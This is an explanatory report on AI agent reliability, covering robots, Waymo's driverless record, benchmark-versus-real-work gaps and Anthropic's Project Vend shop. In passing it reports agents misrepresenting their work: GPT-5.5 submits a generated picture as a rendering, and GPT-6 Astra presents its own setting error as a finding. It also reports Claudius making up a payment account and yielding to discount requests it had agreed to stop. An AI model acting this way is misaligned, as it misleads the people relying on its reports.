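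These methods have worked very well for some kinds of movement. Aljalbout and colleagues point to four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that have beaten human champions in races. Contact and soft materials remain difficult, and most housework and factory work involves them.

### Practising on real robots

The alternative is to learn directly from the real world. Companies now train robot foundation models, each on data from many tasks and often many types of robot. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, makes a series of these models with names that begin with the Greek letter π.

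In *π∗0.6* (2025), the robot practised on real hardware and the model learned from the results. This practice more than doubled throughput (successes per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate for making espresso and folding varied laundry. For assembling boxes, a longer task, throughput fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

Robots face a tougher test at customers' sites. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use its π0.6 model. Ultra, which packs online orders, filmed a robot working a full shift in a customer's warehouse at 96.4% autonomy. The other company measures autonomy as a share of working time. If Ultra does too, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in every eight hours. Ultra's remote staff step in when the model has trouble, and their corrections become training data.

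The other company, Weave, folds laundry. Adding its own data to the model's early training reduced repeated missed grasps by 42% and interventions by 50% per load. The gain came from more experience of the same job rather than new facts about shirts. The companies chose to publish these figures, and one filmed shift can't show how reliable the robot is over a year.

In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* described a wider group of early users in farming, cooking, construction and manufacturing. Their problems sound like the ones Salvatier had with his staircase. A garment was inside out, an ingredient would not stay in its scoop, or a part landed in the wrong position. Some robots also had network trouble, because the models ran on distant computers. The company gave no success rates.

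### Long tasks in unfamiliar rooms

Homes are harder than warehouses because each one is different. The company's later model, described in *π0.7* (2026), was trained with artificial delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that it could cope with late commands. The researchers tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, using 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each. It did much better than earlier models.

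The measure was the share of instructions the robot followed, which is more generous than the share of scenarios it completed. A robot that followed 90% of instructions would finish a sequence of five only 59% of the time if its failures were independent.

π0.7 also still needs help with unfamiliar jobs. Told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, as Physical Intelligence showed in its announcement. One of the researchers told reporters about an early version of this experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain*, half an hour spent improving the explanation raised this to 95%. That failure was mostly missing information, even though it would have looked like clumsiness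 to anyone watching.

Tests on humanoid robots show the effect of task length more clearly. *ζ0* (2026) compared five models on six tasks with a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, running each model ten times per task. Three of the tasks, such as clearing a table, were long and required several stages to succeed in a row. The best model, one of the researchers' own, succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on the long tasks and 28 of 30 on the other three. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 19 trials on the long tasks and 26 on the others. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 succeeded in at most 6 trials on the long tasks but at least 24 on the others.

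If each long task consisted of three independent stages, each as reliable as a shorter task, the best model would succeed 81% of the time and GR00T 65%. They actually succeeded 77% and 63% of the time, so multiplying the stages' success rates would account for most of the drop. It would not account for most of the drop for π0.5, which should have succeeded at least half the time by the same calculation. That model may have struggled with particular stages, or its early slips may have made later stages harder. *HEX* (2026) reports success rates of 73% and 87% on two long household tasks with a humanoid, and describes errors that cascade from one stage to the next.

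### GPT-6 Astra on eight robots

The models described so far specialize in robotics. In October 2026, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model, could also control robots, both simulated and real.

In simulation, the model first studied successful demonstrations and wrote itself notes and small programs. It could then take up to ten times the official number of steps. It succeeded more than 95% of the time on several benchmarks and 81.9% on RoboDojo, a harder test of precise two-handed work. The extra steps roughly tripled its success on RoboDojo, because it often detected a failed movement and tried again.

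On eight real robots, the model received no demonstrations and usually had an hour for each trial. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task on real robots | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigating and searching | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The numbers are small enough that a robot able to insert a plug one time in five would still fail 11 times in a row about 9% of the time. The researchers also changed several things at once when they moved to real robots, including removing the demonstrations and replacing the step limit with a time limit, so the results do not isolate the effect of physical reality. The order of difficulty is still informative, because placing a solid block tolerates an error of a few millimetres and inserting a plug does not.

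GPT-6 Astra, controlling a pair of robotic hands, failed to grasp a toy in all three attempts. It succeeded in all three when a person wrote it a set of ready-made hand movements. Those movements gave the model information but also did part of the work for it, so the result does not show whether it had lacked the information or the ability to do that part itself.

In another failure, a single-armed robot dropped a flower beside a vase instead of putting it in, because its close-up camera was on the wrist holding the stem and could not show the opening. A two-armed robot had the same problem, so GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the opening, and then inserted the flower.

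On long simulated tasks, the model sometimes undid its own progress. In one task, it had stored a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, but then it went back to adjust an earcup, pulled the headphones off their stand and ran out of steps. In a case from *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), it opened a drawer as instructed, but the open drawer then blocked its way to the bowl it was supposed to put inside.

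### Why a robot cannot just keep trying

The extra steps that helped GPT-6 Astra in simulation are much riskier on real hardware. If a gripper touches the table too hard, a safety system stops the arm, which usually ends the trial. One robotic hand had to stop after repeated attempts at a grasp heated it to 62°C. Both attempts to collect flowers with another robot ended when its torso overheated. Some mistakes also can't be undone. In a simulated task, the robot tipped over a cup and set it upright again, but the liquid had already spilled onto the table.

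A simulator also pauses while the model computes. On RoboDojo, the standard limits allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, but the model spent an average of 55 minutes on computation. On a real humanoid robot, computation took up about 90% of each run, and one object-handling trial lasted more than an hour.

Researchers built a simulated apartment where time kept passing while the model worked. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg in a pan and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner went off about 90 seconds too late, and the egg had charred. In another run, the model opened a refrigerator to put away milk, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes.

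These examples are few, and faster models would burn food less often. Smaller robot models already react many times a second, and combining one with GPT-6 Astra helped on RoboDojo when Astra checked the movements the smaller model proposed. But checking also takes time, so the combination does not eliminate the delay.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Driverless cars have faced these problems for longer than any other robots that share space with the public. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at the car maker Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the experience in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo, Google's driverless-car project, took him for a drive around Palo Alto that went perfectly. The product seemed close, but it took many more years.

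Karpathy calls those years a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, at 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. Karpathy's claim is that each further nine takes the same amount of work. In symbols, if *w* is the work needed for one nine, the failure rate after total work *E* is

$$f = 10^{-E/w}.$$

Each extra nine of reliability takes the same effort and makes failures ten times rarer. The number of failures removed does shrink, from 9 in every 100 attempts for the second nine to 9 in every 1,000 for the third. But if an agent's steps were independent, an extra nine per step would let it finish jobs ten times as long.

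The claim is a practitioner's recollection, and nobody can test it precisely. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years, but did not say whether he meant per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. Waymo's recent figures show that the choice of unit matters a great deal.

### Waymo's record to late 2026

Waymo now runs a commercial driverless service in 13 American metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). The German version, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports a fleet of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

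The best public evidence comes from California, where companies have to report to a state regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures for July to September 2026, when Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles and completed 4.08 million rides. In September, they completed about 357,000 rides a week.

The cars had 201 collisions, counting even minor contact, or one every 166,000 miles. They also stopped 161,824 times for help from remote staff, or about once every 200 miles. They drove 99.9994% of miles without a collision (five nines) and about 99.5% without a request for help (two nines). Measured per ride, the second figure would be about 96%, barely more than one nine, because the cars made about 4 requests for every 100 rides.

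A request for help is usually a much smaller problem than a collision. It is closer to what friction means for an agent, because the car hasn't failed but can't finish the job without help. Waymo's cars made the same number of requests per mile in the spring and summer quarters, although their collision rate fell by about 40%.

### Better models, or easier conditions?

Waymo's record combines several kinds of progress, and no published figure separates them. Better driving software probably explains some of the fall in collisions, since the remote staff who help stopped cars can't brake for a moving one in an emergency. But the cars also drove different routes, because Waymo suspended freeway driving in the spring and resumed it only gradually from the end of July. Nearly half of the summer's miles were driven without passengers. Either change could have affected the collision rate.

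Much of the service's reliability comes from choosing where to drive. Waymo maps each area in detail before opening it and expands gradually. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five regions (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Limiting the area greatly reduces the number of rare difficulties the software must handle. The 13 metropolitan areas are therefore stronger evidence that Waymo can repeat this process than that its cars could cope on an arbitrary road.

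Driverless cars still rely on help from remote staff. In the California figures, a car needs help once in 200 miles, so it does most of its own driving. Karpathy therefore overstated the staff's role when he told Patel that the companies hadn't really removed the driver but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". But the companies still need enough staff to respond, and the workload grows with the number of miles driven.

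### The San Francisco power cut

Many driverless cars needed help at the same time on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit San Francisco. It darkened nearly a third of the city and at one point affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights failed across the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

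Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over.

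A made-up example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,000 cars each send staff one question every five hours, and each answer takes a minute. That makes 200 minutes of work per hour, enough for three to four people. If the lights go out and each car sends a question every ten minutes, the work rises to 6,000 minutes per hour and needs 100 people, even though the cars drive as well as before and the questions are no harder.

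Other difficulties made the delays worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Without a connection, a car can't send a request for help. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that staff might have to move particular cars first to clear a jam, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

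Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in minor power cuts. After the San Francisco outage, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Missing information had been part of the problem, since a dark traffic light is easier to interpret when the whole district is known to have lost power. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

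### What carries over to software agents

Waymo completed a perfect drive long before it offered a public service, and the same gap appears in software. An agent that completes a task once may not complete it every time, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench showed.

Office agents could also create a backlog like the one in San Francisco if they keep stopping for confirmation, as GPT-5 did with the hotel expense claims. A company can assign someone to answer one such agent, but if it has thousands, they may all stop on the same morning because a supplier has changed its login page. Formulas that assume independent failures will underestimate how many people the company needs that day.

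The comparison is weaker for tasks that an agent can retry. A coding agent can restore its files, run its program a hundred times and discard 99 of the attempts, while a car has one attempt at each junction. Most web pages stay the same between a model's actions, though logins expire and new emails arrive. Software is also much cheaper to copy than a car. Karpathy agreed with Patel on this point, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

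Software is cheap to copy, but its mistakes can come quickly and do great damage. Patel noted that a person makes a driving mistake about once in seven years, and that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make its first mistake much sooner because it works so fast. Karpathy added that a software mistake can do almost unlimited damage, since one security hole can expose the personal details of millions of people.

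Patel suggested that teams building driverless cars spent years teaching the cars to see and to show some common sense, abilities that today's models have from the start. Putting an agent into a new profession might then be more like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well. The experiments with eight robots partly support both views. A general model picked up and placed solid objects almost every time without training for those particular robots, but it never managed to insert a plug.

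Driving is also a single job, as Karpathy pointed out, while software work includes many more kinds of task. Waymo can study how its cars handle a traffic light that has lost power, then send one correction to all of them. An agent that learns one company's expense portal may gain very little when it moves to another company's, so developers may have to repeat the work of adding each nine of reliability for every kind of task.

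## How far do benchmark scores overstate performance in real work?

Most of the evidence about office agents comes from benchmarks, which leave out many of the difficulties of a real job. How far their scores overstate performance varies widely. In software, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed a well-known benchmark's tests. On a set of real freelance projects, the best agent in July 2026 matched the paid professional's work on about one in six.

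Friction, missing information and stricter grading can each produce a gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work. If the cause is stricter grading, the agent's work may be just as good as it was on the benchmark, but a client notices faults that a test program can't detect.

### What benchmarks leave out

| Feature of real work | What a typical benchmark has instead |
|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Instructions that state exactly what to produce |
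| Other people | An agent working alone, with every fact in its files |
| Changing systems | The same starting state for every run |
| Irreversible actions | Mistakes that cost nothing except points |
| Standards no program can check | Automatic tests |

Systems that change mostly add friction. Unclear goals and facts that only other people know mostly leave the agent without information, and standards that no program can check make the grading stricter. Any friction does more harm when actions are irreversible, because the agent cannot try again.

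Researchers remove these features because they need to give every agent the same task, run it many times and score thousands of runs cheaply. But tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* points out. METR therefore expects every benchmark to be easier than real tasks in the same field.

Even benchmarks that take their tasks from paid work are fairly tidy. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession.

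### Messier tasks in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues at METR tried to measure this tidiness by scoring each of the 104 longer tasks in their original suite on 16 "messiness" factors. These are ways in which difficult real-world work tends to differ from test tasks, such as limited resources, an unfamiliar kind of problem, or an environment that changes while the agent is working.

Longer tasks are harder for agents, so the researchers controlled for length when comparing messy tasks with clean ones. The models still did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at a similar rate on both kinds as new models came out, with no sign of levelling off on the messier tasks. If the same is true outside the suite, agents' performance in real offices will lag behind their benchmark scores but keep rising with them.

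METR's task suite can't establish how much small accumulated difficulties hurt agents in real work. METR scored every task automatically, so even the messiest tasks had results that a program could check. The messiness score also combines friction from a changing environment with the difficulty of unfamiliar problems, where the agent may lack knowledge, so the total can't show which one caused a failure.

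The failed runs suggested to Kwa and colleagues that agents struggled most when they got no feedback on whether an action had worked, and when they had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to. Without feedback, a small mistake can go unnoticed for many steps, and an agent that doesn't look for information can lack a fact it could have found.

One kind of friction, repeating a failed action, had already become much rarer. It was the main problem in 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but in only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, a later OpenAI model. Giving up too early became more common, rising from 8 runs to 16, although o1's failures came from harder tasks.

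### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the best direct comparison of a benchmark with a professional standard. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from large open-source software projects. The agent receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and it passes if its change to the code (a patch) satisfies a set of automatic tests. In the real project, a maintainer would also have to read the patch and agree to merge it into the official code.

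METR hired four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

Code review is partly a matter of taste, so METR also submitted 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score was 50%.

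On this adjusted scale, scores averaged 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when tests did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Holding the models to the same standard as human programmers whose work was good enough to use therefore removes nearly a third of the gap.

The maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests checked, so the whole difference in results comes from stricter grading, not from added friction or lost information. Friction or missing information may still explain why the patches fell short.

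Some of the rejected patches did not properly solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. When a convention is unwritten, the agent lacks information, and METR thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality complaints. A patch that breaks code elsewhere looks more like a mistake in execution, which the agent might have caught by checking further.

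The agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the patch. But METR also made the comparison easier for the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually expect a programmer to supply.

METR also found some evidence that the gap was growing. Scores based on maintainers' judgments rose about 10 points a year more slowly than scores based on tests, but this result is fragile. The difference shrank to 4 points, with a large margin of error, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. In scikit-learn, the maintainer scores rose faster than the test scores. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the current size of the gap is also uncertain.

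An earlier METR comparison in 2025 covered one model and 18 tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Most of what is known about mergeable code therefore concerns small repairs, where an agent has fewer chances to go wrong.

### Why passing code may not save time

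In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now thinks the difference between passing tests and satisfying maintainers may be part of the explanation.

A little arithmetic shows how a capable model could slow someone down. Suppose a developer needs time *T* to write the code alone. Briefing an AI, waiting for it and checking its attempt takes time *c*, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the developer throws away bad attempts and starts again, the job takes an average of

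$$c + (1-p)T.$$

This is less than *T* only when *c* is less than *pT*. If half the attempts are good enough, then briefing, waiting and checking must together take less than half as long as doing the job by hand. For a developer who knows the code well, *T* is small, so the condition is hard to meet. It is easier to meet when bad attempts are easy to repair.

The trial is dated because it tested the tools of early 2025. The condition still applies to today's agents, but *p* is now much higher for many kinds of work.

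### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index uses complete jobs from the freelance market, in fields such as architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, about 25 hours each, and are worth more than $140,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

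When the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the index in 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model without surface textures and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a true rendering.

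The Center for AI Safety also tested an automatic judge, an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models' overall success rate. Then they tried it on two models it had not seen before:

| Model | Human evaluators | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
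| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The work was the same in each row, so grading alone could inflate a score two- or threefold. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order. It had trouble scoring the work accurately because that requires skill with the same professional software that agents struggle to use. To catch GPT-5.5's false picture, for instance, the judge needed to open the 3D model and look at the shapes.

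Accumulated friction does not explain the low scores on this index very well. The success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed, but it would have fallen if every hour of a project brought the same risk of a ruinous mistake. The agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, yet they finished some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

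The evidence on length is thin because success rates of 6.3% and 15.8% on 240 projects amount to only 15 and 38 successes. Human hours may also be a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. Even so, the pattern suggests that agents failed more because they lacked particular skills, such as transcribing music by ear, than because the jobs were long. METR noticed something similar in 2025 on a benchmark of freelance programming, where o1 did not do significantly worse on the more expensive jobs.

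Agents could correct some of their mistakes once something pointed them out. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would. This improved the results, although the second agent added no facts about the project.

### Professional tasks and simulated workdays

Other tests with tasks from working life give very different scores. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 expert-contributed tasks from 55 occupations, including finance, law and manufacturing. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of them and Fable 5 passed 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

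The College Fix's *Far from human-level* quotes the Berkeley researchers as saying that every leading agent they tested scored 0% on the hardest group of tasks, while Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives 2.6%. Experts keep submitting new tasks, so the two figures may come from different versions of the benchmark. The researchers say the hardest tasks need sustained reasoning, deep knowledge of a field and reliable execution over a long time. Agents could therefore fail because of lack of ability, lack of knowledge or friction, and a pass rate does not separate the three.

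ORGWorld, a newer benchmark, includes several conditions that most benchmarks remove. Its agents must work through a simulated nine-hour workday without constant direction, while their duties change and the organisation's rules still apply. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%.

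That spread suggests that messy work doesn't defeat all agents equally. All 18 models worked through the same kind of simulated day, and the best completed more than three times as many days as most of the others. But a simulated colleague may be more helpful than a real one, as Tang and colleagues found when they compared a language model's answers with those of human participants.

Agents can also do well under human graders when the work is simple in form. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-only tasks from an American government database of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. In 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%.

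These models were older than the ones that failed most of the freelance projects, and people graded both, so human grading alone does not explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The text-only tasks did not involve inspecting 3D models, synchronising video or logging in to a portal, which removed most of the interface friction and the need for many skills. The two groups of graders may also have applied different standards, since matching a professional's finished work is a demanding one.

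### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, where it knows the required standard well. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand several of his tasks to agents, and they failed all of them (*How close is AI to taking my job?*).

The organisation later expanded the experiment to 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

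In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have sent back any of this work if a person had handed it in. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a November test of six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general ability. None met the standard for employees.

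Meeting most of the requirements is much easier than meeting all of them, because even a small chance of failing each one adds up. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the agents earned a disproportionate share of their points on the easier requirements. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a trial experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. A researcher could have fixed this in a minute by raising the limit, but the agent presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Failing to suspect the setting was an error of judgement that did far more harm than the original mistake in execution.

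Missing context seems a better explanation for some of the design work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The agent did not infer the house style from the examples. This resembles Patel's argument that good notes cannot replace practice. A written rule about clutter might have helped, and testing one would show whether the agent didn't know the standard or couldn't meet it.

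Agents generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgement. That counts against friction as the main cause here, because coding also involves many small steps and gives an agent as many chances to make mistakes. However, a coding agent can run its program to see whether it works and fix small mistakes before anyone else sees them, whereas an agent doing design work has no similar test for clutter.

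### Working through a screen

The clearest evidence of friction comes from agents that use ordinary programs by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In July 2025, METR used published benchmark scores to estimate time horizons in several fields. The horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, mathematics and science questions, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, at around two minutes.

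The difference is surprising, because clicking through a form takes less expertise than writing a program. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. In those cases the agent had presumably chosen a button but could not click it reliably. METR doubted that inaccurate clicks fully explained the difference, because agents also did poorly on WebArena, a set of web tasks in which they could read the underlying structure of the page.

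METR's estimate was rough because it had only overall scores for most of these benchmarks and assumed that success fell with task length about as quickly as in software. It also found that computer use was improving at a similar rate to the other fields but was about two years behind them.

Computer use has improved greatly since then. If the time horizon doubled every four months, a two-minute horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about an hour by November 2026. That roughly fits the result on OSWorld 2.0, where Claude Opus 5 completed just under a third of tasks that typically take a person more than an hour and a half.

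OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much higher score on the same benchmark, 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. These scores probably include partial credit, because Claude Opus 5 also scored in that range when partial credit was counted. Software horizons have also grown, and METR can no longer measure the longest ones reliably, so nobody knows exactly how far computer use still lags behind.

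The strategy card game Slay the Spire also tests this skill, because an agent has to click the right things on the screen for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98%.

At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players. It won 98% of the easier games, which use the same buttons, and could hardly have done so if it often misclicked. Its losses at the highest difficulty therefore come mainly from weaker strategy, though harder games may also leave less room for its remaining slips.

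Agents do much worse in programs they have rarely seen. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 tasks in five less common professional applications: a video editor, a 3D modelling program, a circuit designer, a tool for analysing flights and one for building automated workflows. In June 2026 the best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people without expertise in these programs completed more than 80%.

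The human result largely rules out a lack of specialist knowledge as the cause of the agents' failures, because the people lacked it too. But the tasks were unfamiliar and also required a good sense of time, diagrams and three-dimensional space. An agent that cannot tell which of two objects is in front lacks an ability, so removing small obstacles would not help it much. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would have to set the same visual problems in a program the agents already knew.

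### When scores are too low

Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains how this happens in coding. People in open-source projects often discuss a problem at length, so its written description may not match the final code or tests. A programmer wrote those tests to check one particular change, so they can reject a different solution that works equally well. The agent then fails because it lacks information that the original programmer had.

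Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. If a tenth of the problems were impossible, an agent that scored 80% would have solved 89% of the others. Such flaws extend well beyond coding. Of the eight benchmarks in Epoch's October 2026 round of reviews, one passed, three were flawed and four did not provide enough information to judge.

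The harness also affects results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench and for GPT-5.4 on long web tasks. A low score may therefore come from difficulties that a better harness would remove, and a company that gives the same model better tools may get much better work from it.

An agent can also run out of time or money. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. It set the budgets high enough that agents would seldom reach them. Earlier agents had weaker harnesses, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% probably comes from better conditions, and the first score probably understated what the 2025 models could do.

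Comparisons with people need a human baseline too. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that real projects had accepted, and a second freelancer would probably not match the first on every project in the Remote Labor Index. An automation rate of 100% is therefore a stricter target than matching an ordinary professional.

Dropping tasks that agents have mastered can also lower a score. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A company that looked only at the remaining tasks would miss this practical use of the model.

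On SWE-bench Verified, overly lenient tests distorted scores much more than overly strict ones, at least for models from 2024 and 2025. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected for 27 problems, and found only one problem where they would have accepted a rejected patch. They rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, even after adjustment for how they treated human-written code.

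## What happens when agents run a shop or a research project on their own?

Most benchmark tasks end within a few hours, and the agent starts the next one afresh. When an agent runs a business, the effects of its earlier decisions carry over, so a discount it gives on Monday can leave the business short of cash on Friday. Since 2025, several organisations have let agents run real or simulated small businesses for weeks or months.

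### The fridge in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, contacted wholesalers and answered customers on the office chat system. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesalers.

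Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but it lost money. Its biggest loss came from selling metal cubes, which became popular after one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

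Claudius repeated some mistakes after acknowledging them. An employee questioned its 25% staff discount, given that about 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Customers kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that Claudius's training to be helpful made it too willing to say yes, so forgetfulness was probably not the only cause. Many of those customers were also trying to trick it, a problem few real shops have.

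### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a more successful business, which now rarely had a losing week and had added machines in New York and London. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also had a customer database, a web browser, payment links to collect money before ordering, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

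One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before answering a request for it. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Claudius could already search the web in the first phase, so the procedure mainly made it carry out a step it had been skipping. This suggests some of the early losses came from friction. But Anthropic also changed the models and tools, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can say how much the procedure contributed.

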